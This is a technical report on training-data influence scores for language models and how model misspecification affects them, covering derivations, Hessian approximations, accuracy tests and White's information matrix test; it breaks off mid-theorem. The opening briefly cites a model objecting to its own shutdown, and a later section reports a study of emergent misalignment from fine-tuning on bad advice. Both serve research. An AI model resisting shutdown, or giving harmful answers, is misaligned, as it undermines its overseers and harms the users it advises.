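# Training-data influence scores under model misspecification

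## What influence scores are and how they are computed

A training-data influence score estimates how much a chosen output of a machine-learning model would change if one training example had counted for slightly more during training. Researchers compute these scores for language models to learn which training texts led a model to write a particular passage. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) describes a passage in which a model objected to its own shutdown. The model might have nearly copied something in its training data, or it might have drawn on themes scattered across thousands of stories about machines and survival. If it had copied, the highest-scoring training texts would contain almost the same words.

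Influence scores are a form of training-data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour to its training examples. The direct method is to delete an example, retrain the model and compare the results, which requires a full training run for each example. Influence scores replace those runs with a calculation on the finished model. The calculation comes from classical statistics, where many results depend on whether the model is misspecified. A model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters reproduces the distribution that generated the data, which is almost certainly true of language models.

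### The formula

Write θ for the vector of all the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The loss L(z, θ) measures how badly the model with parameters θ predicts example z; for a language model it is the negative log-probability of the text, summed over its tokens. The training loss is the average over the N training examples:

J(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ)

The gradient ∇L(z, θ) has one entry per parameter, giving the rate at which the loss on z changes as that parameter increases. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. It describes curvature, or how quickly the gradient of that loss changes as the parameters move. The query f(θ) is the output whose dependence on the training data someone wants to measure. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used the log-probability of a completion given its prompt as the query in *Studying Large Language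 Model Generalization with Influence Functions*.

Suppose training has found the parameters θ* that minimise J. At a minimum the gradient vanishes, so ∇J(θ*) = 0. Now give one example z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises J(θ) + ε L(z, θ). The minimum moves to a new point θ(ε), and there the gradient of the new objective vanishes:

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

This equation holds for every small ε, so the derivative of its left side with respect to ε is zero too. Taking that derivative and then setting ε to zero leaves

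H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0, and hence dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The chain rule converts the shift in the parameters into a shift in the query:

I(z) = df/dε = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The influence score is minus the query's gradient, times the inverse Hessian, times the example's gradient. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) derive the parameter shift from a Taylor expansion and interpret it as a single Newton step on a quadratic approximation of the loss. The derivation requires a twice-differentiable loss, an invertible Hessian, and parameters at the minimum. It requires no assumption about where the data came from.

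Adding a second copy of z corresponds to ε = 1/N and deleting z to ε = −1/N, so the predicted effect of deletion is −I(z)/N. For example, if the model is a single number θ fitted to ten data points by squared error, the best θ is their mean. If the mean is 5 and one of the points is 14, the formula predicts that deleting this point lowers the mean by (14 − 5)/10 = 0.9, while the true drop is 1.0. The error comes from treating a finite deletion as an infinitesimal one, and it shrinks as the dataset grows.

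Sign conventions differ between papers and often cause confusion. This report keeps the minus sign in the formula, so a positive score always means that giving the example more weight raises the query. When the query is the log-probability of an output, examples with positive scores support that output. When the query is the loss on a test example, examples with positive scores are harmful, which is how Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) read them in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*. Other papers flip the sign. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) defines the score as minus the derivative of the loss, so a positive score means that removing the example would lower the model's confidence. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, print the formula without a minus sign. Merging scores from two code libraries without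 checking their sign conventions can reverse the ranking.

Dropping H⁻¹ and comparing only gradients can change whether a training example scores as helpful or harmful. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and scored the training images for one test image of a 7. Without the inverse Hessian, every training 7 scored as helpful and every 1 as harmful. With it, many of the 7s scored as harmful, because the model treated them as very different from the test image. The inverse Hessian accounts for how much the loss on the other training examples rises when the parameters change. An example moves the parameters further in a direction where that loss rises little.

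### From robust statistics to language models

Influence scores have roots in statistics that predate the wide use of neural networks. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, studied essentially the first derivative of an estimator, treated as a function of the whole data distribution, to see how robust the estimator is to small disturbances. Regression analysts worried more practically that a few odd data points might be driving a fit. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, proposed a measure of each point's contribution to a least-squares estimate. Cook and Weisberg (1982), in *Residuals and Influence in Regression*, supplied the result that machine-learning papers now cite for the parameter shift, and described attempts to base such diagnostics on the influence curve. Cook (1986) doubted that foundation because the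 curve relies on a functional of the true underlying distribution, and thought it might be "more of a hindrance than a help" for this purpose.

Datasets in that period were tiny. Koh and Liang mention an example from 1980 with 24 data points and 10 parameters. Their 2017 paper applied the method to deep learning, and by 2022 the largest models anyone had used it on were vision networks with 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues then applied it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. More recently, *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) scored 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for a model with 70 billion parameters.

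### Working without the Hessian

A model with p parameters has a Hessian with p² entries. For 52 billion parameters, that is about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, which take up about eleven billion terabytes at four bytes each. Forming the matrix takes on the order of Np² operations, and inverting it takes on the order of p³. The matrix can remain large even after heavy compression. Li and colleagues compress the gradients of a single layer of GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters, by a factor of sixteen, and the resulting curvature matrix still needs more than 80 gigabytes.

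The formula requires only the product of H⁻¹ with a vector, called an inverse-Hessian-vector product, and not H⁻¹ itself. Computing H⁻¹∇f first, once for each query, leaves only a dot product with the gradient of each training example. The other order would require solving a new linear system for every example.

One family of methods gets this product by iteration. Multiplying the Hessian by a given vector costs about as much as computing a gradient, and nobody has to write the matrix down to do it. Koh and Liang used two solvers built on this fact. Conjugate gradients searches for the vector t that minimises ½tᵀHt − vᵀt, which is exactly H⁻¹v, but each step passes over the whole training set. LiSSA, a stochastic method, samples a few examples per step and repeats the update

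r ← v + (I − H)r

where I is the identity matrix and the loss is on a scale that keeps every curvature at or below 1. The update sums a geometric series. With a single parameter of curvature 0.5, the running total is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which approaches 2, the inverse of 0.5. If the curvature were 0.001, each term would be only a tenth of a per cent smaller than the one before, and the sum would need thousands of terms. Neural networks have many such nearly flat directions, so LiSSA often runs for thousands of steps, and it has to start again for each new query.

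Flat directions also make the inverse unstable, so nearly everyone adds damping, which replaces H with H + λI for some positive constant λ. Along a direction of curvature c, the method then multiplies by 1/(c + λ) instead of 1/c. With λ = 0.01, the multiplier falls only from 1 to 0.99 for a direction of curvature 1, but from 10,000 to about 99 for a direction of curvature 0.0001. Damping also makes the calculation usable when training stopped short of a minimum and some curvatures are slightly negative, provided λ exceeds the most negative of them in size. Koh and Liang set λ = 0.01 for a small convolutional network and point out that this amounts to adding a quadratic penalty on the parameters. Grosse and colleagues set it separately for each layer, at a tenth of that layer's average curvature. As λ grows, the damped inverse approaches a multiple of the identity, and the ranking of training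 examples gets closer to the one produced by the plain comparison of gradients, which failed on the handwritten 7s.

Grosse and colleagues avoided iteration. They replaced the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which leaves out the Hessian's terms involving second derivatives of the network's outputs and never has negative curvature. They then approximated this matrix in a form that is easy to invert, starting from K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which relies on the way gradients factor within a layer. A layer with M inputs and P outputs has MP weights. For a single token, the gradient for the weight connecting input j to output i is the activation at input j times the gradient backpropagated to output i.

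K-FAC makes two approximations. It treats different layers as unrelated, so each layer has its own block of the curvature matrix. Within a layer, it treats the input activations as independent of the gradient signals at the outputs. Each block then factors into two smaller matrices: A, which holds the average products of pairs of input activations, and S, which holds the average products of pairs of output signals. The block's entry for any two weights is an entry of A times an entry of S. This makes the block the Kronecker product A ⊗ S, whose inverse is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹. Applying the inverse to a gradient, arranged as a P × M matrix V, gives S⁻¹VA⁻¹. For a layer with a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs, the full block would have a trillion entries, while A and S have a million each.

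A and S determine a set of perpendicular directions for the layer, and K-FAC crudely approximates the curvature along each direction as the product of one number from A and one from S. EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, keeps the directions but measures the curvature along each one separately, as the average squared gradient in that direction. There are MP such numbers, no more than there are weights, so storing them is practical. To apply the damped inverse, EK-FAC rotates the gradient into these directions, divides each coordinate by its measured curvature plus λ, and rotates back.

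In a transformer, the architecture of current language models, the same weights act on every token of a text, so the text's gradient is a sum over tokens whose terms may correlate. The curvature for T tokens would be T times that of a single token if the terms were independent, and T² times if they were identical. Real text falls between the two, and where it falls varies by direction. Grosse and colleagues suspect that directions tied to grammar behave almost independently from token to token, and that directions tied to a document's topic do not. They therefore fitted A and S as though tokens were independent, but measured the corrected curvatures with the exact summed gradients. They applied the method only to the multilayer-perceptron layers, which contain most of a transformer's parameters, and held the attention weights fixed, so their scores omit any influence that runs through attention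 weights.

Zhu and Cangelosi argue that EK-FAC's error is much smaller than LiSSA's for large models, but their bound assumes that the true matrix and its approximation share the same directions and differ only in the curvatures along them, which is not guaranteed. Grosse and colleagues warn that correlations between tokens could produce terms that EK-FAC's directions fail to capture. LiSSA gets closer to the right answer the longer it runs, while EK-FAC is much faster but has an error that more computation does not reduce.

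Once the inverse can be computed efficiently, the training gradients become the bottleneck. Scoring every text in a pretraining corpus requires a gradient for each, which takes as much compute as pretraining did. Grosse and colleagues tried scoring only the 10,000 texts that shared the most distinctive words with the query. This is quick, but it excludes the cases in which a model generalises between texts with few words in common. For most of their analysis they instead scanned at least ten million unfiltered sequences and used each training gradient for many queries, compressing the query gradients so that hundreds fitted in memory at once. Li and colleagues store compressed training gradients so that later queries can reuse them.

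### Two yardsticks of accuracy

An influence score is an estimate, and there are two common ways to check it. The older one is to measure the leave-one-out effect by deleting one example, retraining, and recording how much the query actually changed. Koh and Liang did this for a logistic regression on handwritten digits with 7,840 parameters, and the predicted and actual changes matched closely for the 500 examples with the largest scores. For a convolutional network that had not converged, the correlation over the 100 most influential examples was 0.86. That is fairly high, but the network had only 2,616 parameters, and retraining started from the finished parameters, so the comparison leaves out whatever a fresh start would have changed. For a large language model, the test is impractical for more than a handful of examples.

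Park and colleagues proposed the linear datamodeling score, or LDS, which tests many examples at a time. The procedure is as follows.

1. Draw a number of random subsets of the training set, all of the same size, for instance half the data.
2. Train a model on each subset and record the value of the query.
3. For each subset, add up the influence scores of the examples in it. The sum is the prediction for that subset.
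4. Compute the Spearman rank correlation between predictions and recorded values, and average it over many queries.

An LDS of 1 means the scores rank all the retrained models correctly, and an LDS near 0 means they carry no information about the ranking. Because the LDS depends only on ranks, it is unaffected if all the scores are too large by the same factor, but it is negative if they have the wrong sign. Adding scores is valid to the extent that the first-order approximation holds, and dropping half the data is a far larger change than the infinitesimal one assumed in the derivation. Estimating the LDS requires retraining between 100 and 500 models, so it is practical only for fairly small models. The LDS can also be misleadingly high for a method that is right about broad groups of examples but wrong about individual ones.

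### What people use the scores for

Much of the early use of influence scores was for debugging. Koh and Liang built a model to predict hospital readmission for diabetic patients and deliberately skewed its training data by removing 20 of the 24 children, so that three of the remaining four were readmission cases. The model then misjudged many children in the test set. For one of these errors, they computed scores for all of the roughly 20,000 training patients and found that each of the four children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. The model's coefficients did not reveal this, since 14 other features had larger weights than the one marking a child.

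Research on language models has shifted towards unintended behaviour. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad material makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. A second model, the judge, rated about 45% of its answers to general test questions as misaligned. They built the query from the fine-tuned model's own answers, weighted by the judge's ratings, so that a high score marked an example that pushed the model towards harmful answers. They then checked the scores by retraining, with twelve runs for each way of filtering the data. Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed the rate of misaligned answers. Removing the fifth with the highest scores lowered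 it to about 40%, and removing the fifth with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. A separate classifier that rated how harmful each example looked was a worse guide, since removing the examples it rated most harmful made no significant difference.

By those numbers, a developer who trusts the ranking and deletes a fifth of the data improves the model by about five percentage points if the ranking is right, but makes it worse by nearly ten if the ranking is reversed. The developer cannot detect the mistake from the scores alone. A low score also does not guarantee that an example is safe, since Paulo and colleagues found that models trained only on low-scoring examples still became misaligned. Using scores from another model is risky too. When they filtered OLMo's data with scores computed on Qwen or Llama models, the filtering generally worked less well than with OLMo's own scores.

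## What it means for a model to be misspecified

The influence formula holds whatever distribution the data came from. Whether the model is correct matters when interpreting what the fitted parameters estimate, or when replacing the Hessian with a matrix that matches it only under a correct model. Both cases require an exact definition of correctness.

Suppose the data points come independently from some distribution q. A statistical model is a family of distributions pθ, one for each setting of the parameters θ. Golden, Henley and colleagues (2016), in *Generalized Information Matrix Tests for Detecting Model Misspecification*, call a model misspecified when q lies outside the family, and correctly specified otherwise. The definition applies to the whole family, regardless of how well the model is trained. For example, the family of normal distributions with variance 1 is misspecified for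 data with variance 2, whichever mean is chosen. The same family is correctly specified for normal data with mean 5 and variance 1, even if a programming error sets the fitted mean to 40.

### The closest member of the family

A misspecified model has no true parameter for training to find. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, White (1982) asked whether the fitted parameters still approach a limit as data accumulate, and whether that limit means anything. Huber (1967) had already given very general conditions under which they do. White's central interpretation was that the limit is the member of the family closest to q, which Berk had earlier mentioned in passing in his Bayesian work.

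"Closest" here refers to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average log-ratio between the real probability of a data point and the probability the model gives it:

D(q‖pθ) = E_q[log q(z) − log pθ(z)]

E_q denotes an average over data drawn from q. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. For example, two normal distributions with variance 1 and means 5 and 7 have a divergence of 2 nats, because when the variances are equal, the divergence is the squared difference of the means divided by twice the variance. Swapping the two distributions usually changes the divergence, so it is not a distance in the mathematical sense. With q first, the divergence is large when the model assigns little probability to outcomes that are common under q.

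Training on the negative log-probability minimises this divergence without anyone having to know q. The derivation in Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a set of lecture notes, comes down to splitting the expected loss in two:

E_q[L(z, θ)] = E_q[−log q(z)] + D(q‖pθ)

The first term is the entropy of q, which is the expected loss of predicting with q itself. It does not depend on θ, so the θ that minimises the expected loss also minimises the divergence. Statisticians call this θ the pseudo-true parameter, written θ₀ here. The θ* in the influence formula minimises the loss on N training examples, and it approaches θ₀ as N grows, provided the minimum is unique and the model is reasonably smooth. If the model family contains q, the divergence can reach zero, and θ₀ is the true parameter.

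How useful θ₀ is depends on what one wanted to learn. Someone who fits a normal distribution with variance 1 to skewed incomes still recovers the mean income, because the mean minimizes squared error whatever the shape of the data. Monfort, Trognon and Gourieroux (1984), in *Pseudo Maximum Likelihood Methods*, proved a necessary and sufficient condition for a wrong likelihood to recover means, and the normal likelihood meets it. But someone who fits one shared mean to two equally large groups with means 0 and 10 gets 5, which describes neither group. The estimates tend to follow a bell curve around θ₀ even under what Shalizi, in a review of a book by White, calls "quite ugly" misspecification. The textbook formula for their spread no longer holds, but the sandwich estimator corrects it.

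### The information equality

Two matrices describe the loss around the pseudo-true parameter θ₀. The first is the Hessian, H = E_q[∇²L(z, θ₀)], now averaged over q instead of over the training set. The second is the gradient covariance, G = E_q[∇L(z, θ₀) ∇L(z, θ₀)ᵀ], which measures how much the gradient varies between data points. (G is a covariance because the average gradient is zero at θ₀.) At the true parameter of a correctly specified likelihood, H = G, a result called the information equality.

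To see why, start from the loss L = −log pθ(z). Its gradient is −∇pθ/pθ. Differentiating again with the quotient rule gives

∇²L = ∇L ∇Lᵀ − ∇²pθ / pθ

So far this is only calculus, and it holds for every data point and every θ. Averaging both sides over the real distribution at θ₀ gives

H = G − ∫ q(z) · [∇²pθ(z) / pθ(z)] dz

The next step requires a correct model. If q equals pθ at θ₀, the two cancel inside the integral, leaving ∫ ∇²pθ(z) dz. For ordinary smooth models, we can move the derivatives outside the integral. Probabilities sum to 1 for every θ, so the result is the second derivative of the constant 1, which is zero, and H = G. If q is some other distribution, the two do not cancel, and the integral is the difference between G and H.

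For example, suppose someone fits an exponential distribution, with density λe^(−λx), to a set of waiting times. The loss is λx − log λ, its derivative is x − 1/λ and its second derivative is 1/λ². The best λ is one over the mean waiting time, so H is the square of the mean, while G is the variance of the data. H and G are equal if the waiting times really are exponentially distributed, because the variance of an exponential distribution is the square of its mean. If bus waits instead have a mean of 2 minutes and a variance of 1, then H is 4 and G is 1.

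The Fisher information is easy to mistake for G because both average the outer product of gradients, but G uses labels from the data, while the Fisher information uses labels from the model. Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) warn in *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks* that people often misunderstand how the two are related. When the labels come from the model, the cancellation above happens at every θ. The Fisher information therefore always equals the curvature the model would have if its predictions were true, so it cannot be used to detect a mismatch between those predictions and the actual labels.

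### Two groups with unequal noise

Suppose a model describes 200 data points in two groups of 100, and its only parameters are the group means, μ₁ and μ₂. The model assumes that both groups have variance 1. This is true of the first group, but the second group's variance is 9. The model is misspecified because no choice of μ₁ and μ₂ can change the variance it assumes.

Apart from a constant, the loss on a point y in group 1 is ½(y − μ₁)². Its derivative with respect to μ₁ is −(y − μ₁), its second derivative is 1, and both derivatives with respect to μ₂ are zero. Half the points belong to each group, so averaging the second derivatives over all of them gives

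H = diag(0.5, 0.5)

where diag lists the diagonal entries of a matrix whose other entries are zero. For G, the squared derivative averages 1 in the first group and 9 in the second, and halving these gives

G = diag(0.5, 4.5)

The off-diagonal entries are zero because no point belongs to both groups. These values are for the distribution, and a particular sample of 200 points would give a slightly different G. Labels simulated from the model would have variance 1 in both groups, so the Fisher information is diag(0.5, 0.5), which equals H.

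The pseudo-true parameters are the true means of the two groups, so the model is correct about everything it has parameters for. Its predictions are still poor in the second group, where it assigns almost no density to a point 6 units from the mean, although such a point is only two true standard deviations away. The divergence from the truth is zero in the first group and ½(9 − 1 − log 9), or about 2.9 nats, in the second, an average of 1.45 nats per point. H is the same whether the second group's variance is 9, 1 or 100.

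### White's information matrix test

A researcher who doesn't know q cannot check directly whether the family contains it, but can use White's information matrix test to check whether H and G are equal, as they would be if it did. The researcher fits the model, computes both matrices from the same data, and tests whether they differ by more than chance would explain. With k parameters, each matrix has k(k + 1)/2 distinct entries, which is three in the two-group example. The differences between corresponding entries form a vector s, and the test statistic is n·sᵀΣ⁻¹s, where n is the number of data points and Σ estimates the covariance of √n·s. If H and G are equal, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution in large samples. Otherwise, it grows without limit as data accumulate. In the two-group example, the second diagonal entries differ by 4, whereas chance would move that difference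 by only about 0.07 if the model were correct.

Given enough smoothness, a difference between H and G proves that the model is wrong, but the two can also agree when the model is wrong. Suppose half the buses in the waiting-time example arrive almost at once and the other half after almost exactly 2 minutes. The mean and variance are both about 1, so H and G agree, even though the waiting times form two tight clusters and do not follow an exponential distribution. White's test uses only the entries of these two matrices to compare the data with the model, so it cannot detect a misfit that leaves H and G equal.

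The full test behaved unstably, possibly because it compares so many entries, so for many years people rarely used it outside linear regression. Golden and colleagues, with White as a co-author, built tests that compare fewer numbers. One of them uses only the trace of H⁻¹G, also called the effective dimension, divided by the number of parameters. Under the information equality this ratio is 1, and in the two-group example it is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. The narrower test misses some misspecification that the full test can detect, since true variances of 0.5 and 1.5 would also give a ratio of 1.

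Golden and colleagues tried six such tests on simulated data, in samples of 1,000 to 16,000 records. The correct model was a logistic regression on a predictor, its square and its cube. The wrong one left out the predictor and its square, and included an incorrect transformation and an irrelevant variable. The two models were nearly equal on the usual measure of fit, twice the total loss (9295.69 and 9295.94), and an estimate of their fit to new data did not distinguish them either. All six tests still performed well in the larger samples, and those comparing fewer numbers generally did better. So a model can predict about as well as the correct one even when its H and G clearly differ from each other.

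Nobody could run the full test on a large language model because its matrices are too big to store. The theory behind the test also requires every eigenvalue of H and G to be positive, but *On the interplay between noise and curvature and its effect on optimization* (2019) notes that most eigenvalues of a deep network's Hessian are close to zero.

### Other reasons a model can be off

Overfitting is an error in estimating θ₀, and more data reduces it. With 100 points of variance 9, the estimate of the second group's mean has a standard error of 0.3. With 10,000 points the standard error falls to 0.03, but the assumed variance is as wrong as before. A model can therefore overfit badly even when it is correctly specified, or hardly overfit despite being misspecified. In *Misspecified Universal Learning*, Vituri and Feder (2026) studied how much more loss a learner incurs, in the worst case,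 than the best member of its family. They found that under certain regularity conditions this excess is roughly the same whether the data come from inside the family or from a broader class around it. On their account, the family determines how hard learning is, and misspecification adds a separate loss that no amount of learning removes.

If training stops before the parameters reach θ₀, H and the average outer product of gradients can differ even in a correct model. For example, if the true variance is 1 in both groups of the two-group model and training stops with μ₁ off by 1, the average squared gradient in that group is 2 and the curvature is 1. This difference comes from incomplete training, but it could be mistaken for a failure of the information equality and wrongly attributed to misspecification.

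A model can be misspecified whether or not it has a unique minimum. Swapping two hidden units of a neural network, along with their connections, leaves its output unchanged, so many settings of θ give the same distribution. Statisticians call a model singular when this happens or when its Fisher information has directions of zero curvature, and Naganuma and colleagues describe deep networks as singular on both counts. A singular model may still contain q, in which case it is not misspecified.

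Distribution shift, where a model is applied to data from a different distribution than its training data, is more closely connected to misspecification. Suppose the true relation is y = x² and the model is a straight line through the origin, y = θx. If the training inputs cluster around 1, the best slope is about 1, and if they cluster around 3, it is about 3. The pseudo-true parameter changes even though the relation between x and y stays the same, because the line is fitted to a different part of the curve. A model that could represent y = x² would have the same best setting in both cases. When a model is misspecified, the choice of training data therefore determines which parameter value is being estimated as well as how accurate the estimate is.

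### In what sense language models are misspecified

A correctly specified language model would need one setting of its parameters that gave the right probability to every possible next token after every possible beginning. One obstacle is finite capacity, since a network has a fixed number of parameters and does a limited amount of computation before each token. For example, when a text states the product of two very long numbers, multiplication determines every digit, but a model that has to produce the first digit in a single pass may only be able to guess it. Models also read a limited stretch of text at a time, so they cannot use earlier clues that were available to the author.

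A language model predicts each token in a document from those before it, and the product of these predicted probabilities is a valid probability for the whole document, so the model does not treat the tokens as independent. The training loss, however, adds up documents as though they were independent draws from q, although web pages copy one another and quote the same sources. A researcher who computes G from single tokens and ignores which document they came from also assumes independence.

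In a correctly specified model, pooling a document's tokens would do no harm. At the true parameter, each token's gradient averages to zero given the preceding text, so it is uncorrelated with the gradients of earlier tokens. The covariance of a document's gradient is therefore the sum of its tokens' covariances. In a misspecified model, only the overall average gradient has to be zero. If the model gives chemical terms too little probability, for instance, it will tend to do so repeatedly within a chemistry paper, and the gradients will add up in one direction. Grosse and colleagues suspected such correlations in directions tied to a document's topic. At a minimum of the expected loss, these correlations would themselves be evidence of misspecification.

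The usual remedy is to choose a larger unit of data. For studies that measure the same people repeatedly, Golden and colleagues treat each person's whole record as one data point. Measurements within a record may then depend on each other in any way, as long as the people are independent. The equivalent for text is to compute one gradient per document. This handles repetition within documents but not dependence between them. *Misspecified models with dependent observations* (White and Domowitz, 1982) addresses a problem of this kind in econometrics.

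Training text also comes from mixed sources, such as encyclopedias, forum arguments, code and machine translations. A mixture is itself a distribution, so mixing sources does not by itself make a model misspecified. A flexible enough model can use the opening lines to identify the type of text and predict accordingly. The model is misspecified when the sources differ in a way that its family cannot express, as in the two-group example, where one source is much noisier than the other and the model has no parameter for noise. A language model is far more flexible, but its capacity is limited and shared across all the sources.

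One might doubt that "the distribution of human text" exists, since people wrote these texts once, in a particular order and often in reply to each other. Information theorists have a setting that fits this doubt, in which they treat the data as an arbitrary sequence without assuming a distribution behind it. Vituri and Feder treat this setting as the extreme case of misspecification, where the truth may be any distribution. Anyone with this doubt therefore has even less reason to rely on H = G.

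### A rough size for the capacity gap

Scaling laws give some idea of how much of a language model's loss comes from its limited size. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models and fitted a formula to their losses. With P for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens, it reads

loss = E + A/P^α + B/D^β

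E estimates the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and unlimited data. B/D^β is the loss added by limited data, which relates to estimation. A/P^α is the loss added by limited size, and it is the term closest to the divergence between q and the best member of the family. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated A at 406.4 and α at 0.34. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the size of the OLMo model in the career-advice experiment, P^α is about 2,225, so A/P^α is about 0.18 nats per token. On (geometric) average, such a model gives the actual next token about a sixth less probability than a model of unlimited size would.

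Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed much of the data from a published figure and refitted the formula. They obtained 482 for A and 0.348 for α, which also gives 0.18 nats for 7 billion parameters. This agreement is only partly reassuring, because their value for E is 1.82 and the original is 1.69. The difference of 0.13 nats is most of the size of the 0.18-nat estimate. Dividing a total loss into three parts requires extrapolating to infinitely large models and infinite data, so the division can change easily even when the total hardly does.

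The 0.18 is rough for other reasons too. Any shortcoming that larger models of the same design share, such as a limited context window, is counted in E along with the true entropy of text, so the capacity term may be too small. The capacity term may also be too large, because the fit used the losses that training reached, and the optimiser may not find a big network's best parameters. The number applies to one mixture of text and one tokeniser, and tokens that cover more characters would raise it.

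Even an exact figure in nats would not determine how far apart H and G are. The integral that separates them is zero under a correct model, so one can rewrite it as the integral of (q − pθ) · ∇²pθ/pθ. A small discrepancy between q and pθ still matters if it falls on texts whose probability curves sharply as the parameters change. In the logistic regressions that Golden and colleagues simulated, the fit was almost identical but the matrices differed.

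### Whether a network that can fit anything can be wrong

Some people object that misspecification is a concern only for small models, because a family of large networks should contain the truth. Large networks can fit almost any training set, even one with random labels, and theorems guarantee that a big enough network can approximate any reasonable function.

A model can fit its training set perfectly and still not contain the true distribution. Suppose the two-group model has a separate mean for each of its 200 points. It now fits any data perfectly, but it is still misspecified because it assumes a variance of 1 when the true variance is 9. Every gradient is zero at the fitted parameters, so the measured G is zero, while each diagonal entry of H is 1/200. Both matrices would be unchanged if the true variance were 1, so comparing H and G cannot show whether a model that has memorised its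 training data is misspecified.

The approximation theorems concern networks that may grow without limit, but any actual network has a fixed size. A sequence of increasingly large model families can come arbitrarily close to q without any of them containing it. Similarly, the capacity term of the scaling law, A/P^α, shrinks as P grows but never reaches zero.

The objection holds for a family that contains every distribution. For short texts, one such family is a table with one adjustable probability for each possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table for three-token texts has 1.25 × 10¹⁴ entries, about eighteen thousand times the number of parameters in a 7-billion-parameter network, and each further token multiplies the number of entries by 50,000. A smooth family with fewer parameters than the table has free entries misses almost all the distributions that the table can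 represent. Human text could follow one of the distributions the smaller family does contain, but nobody has given a reason to expect this.

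## What an influence score measures when the model is wrong

An influence score means the same thing whether or not the model is correct, because a misspecified model still has fitted parameters that depend on the training data.

1. The loss has a unique minimum, so that training on given data leads to one setting of the parameters.
2. The loss is smooth enough to differentiate twice.
3. The Hessian at the minimum is invertible.
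4. The calculation uses this Hessian and not a cheaper matrix.

None of the premises requires the model family to contain q, the distribution of the data, or the loss to be a negative log-probability. If training adds a penalty on large parameters, the argument still works, provided the Hessian includes the penalty's curvature. Whether the model is correct becomes relevant when someone violates the fourth premise by using a substitute that only the information equality would justify. The first and third premises also fit large networks poorly, but that would be true even if the networks were correctly specified.

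### The derivative of the pseudo-true parameter

The formula came from giving extra weight to one point in a finite training set. The same steps work for the whole distribution. Mix q with a small share t of a distribution that always produces the example z. The parameters θ(t) that minimise the expected loss under this mixture satisfy

(1 − t) E_q[∇L(·, θ(t))] + t ∇L(z, θ(t)) = 0

Differentiating at t = 0 works as it did for the training set, except for an extra term, −E_q[∇L(·, θ₀)], which vanishes because θ₀ minimises the expected loss. The result is

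dθ/dt = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀)

So the formula gives the derivative of the pseudo-true parameter with respect to the data distribution, in the direction of z. In *Models as Approximations II*, Buja, Berk and colleagues (2016) define influence functions this way for any regression method. They treat a fitted parameter as a statistical functional, a rule that takes a data distribution and returns a value. The mean and the median are both such rules. Under a normal model they estimate the same centre, so someone who believes the model will suspect an error if they disagree. Without that belief, they are two different quantities, each with its own influence function.

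With a training set, we have θ* instead of θ₀ and average over N examples instead of over q. *Likelihood theory* (Breheny, 2025) lists conditions under which θ* approaches θ₀. The parameter space must be closed and bounded, the expected log-likelihood must be continuous with a unique maximum, and the average log-likelihood must approach the expected log-likelihood uniformly. These conditions do not require the model to be correct.

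### Checking the formula on the two groups

In the two-group example, the model assumes variance 1 for both groups of 100 points, but the second group's true variance is 9. Suppose a point in the second group has residual r, so it lies r above the fitted mean, and the query is that mean, μ₂. The query's gradient is (0, 1), the point's gradient is (0, −r), and H⁻¹ is diag(2, 2). The score is therefore 2r, and the predicted change in μ₂ from deleting the point is −2r/200 = −r/100.

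If m is the mean of all 100 points, removing a point at m + r leaves a mean of (100m − (m + r))/99, which is m − r/99. For a point 6 units above the mean, the formula predicts a fall of 0.0600, and the actual fall is 0.0606. The prediction is 1% too small, as it is in the first group, where the assumed variance is right. Any finite deletion causes this error, and misspecification doesn't add to it.

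For some queries, the score depends on the assumed variance, and each score is correct for its own model. Suppose the query is the log-density of a test point in the second group that lies s above the mean. Under the assumed variance of 1, the score is 2rs. With an assumed variance of 9, it would be 2rs/9, because the log-density would respond less to any shift in the mean.

### From one training set to the whole distribution

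The score is an exact derivative for the training set used to compute it. A different training set from the same source would give a different score, so a score from one sample is only an estimate of the population version. In *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics*, Fisher, Liu and colleagues (2022) proved a bound on the error of this estimate that allows the model to be misspecified.

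Their theorem concerns the parameter shift u(z) = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ₀) and its estimate û(z) from N independent examples. The loss must be convex in the parameters, with a unique minimum, and pseudo self-concordant, which means roughly that its third derivative is at most R times its second derivative, for some constant R. The Hessian then stays within a factor of two of its value at θ₀ throughout some neighbourhood of θ₀. For squared loss the third derivative is zero, so R can be 0, while for logistic regression R is the length of the input vector. To limit chance variation, the rescaled gradients must also have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, and the Hessians of single examples must not vary too much around their average. Logistic regression with bounded inputs meets all of these conditions if its Hessian is invertible.

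Once N is large enough, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

‖û(z) − u(z)‖²_H ≤ C · R² p*² log³(p/δ) / (h_min N)

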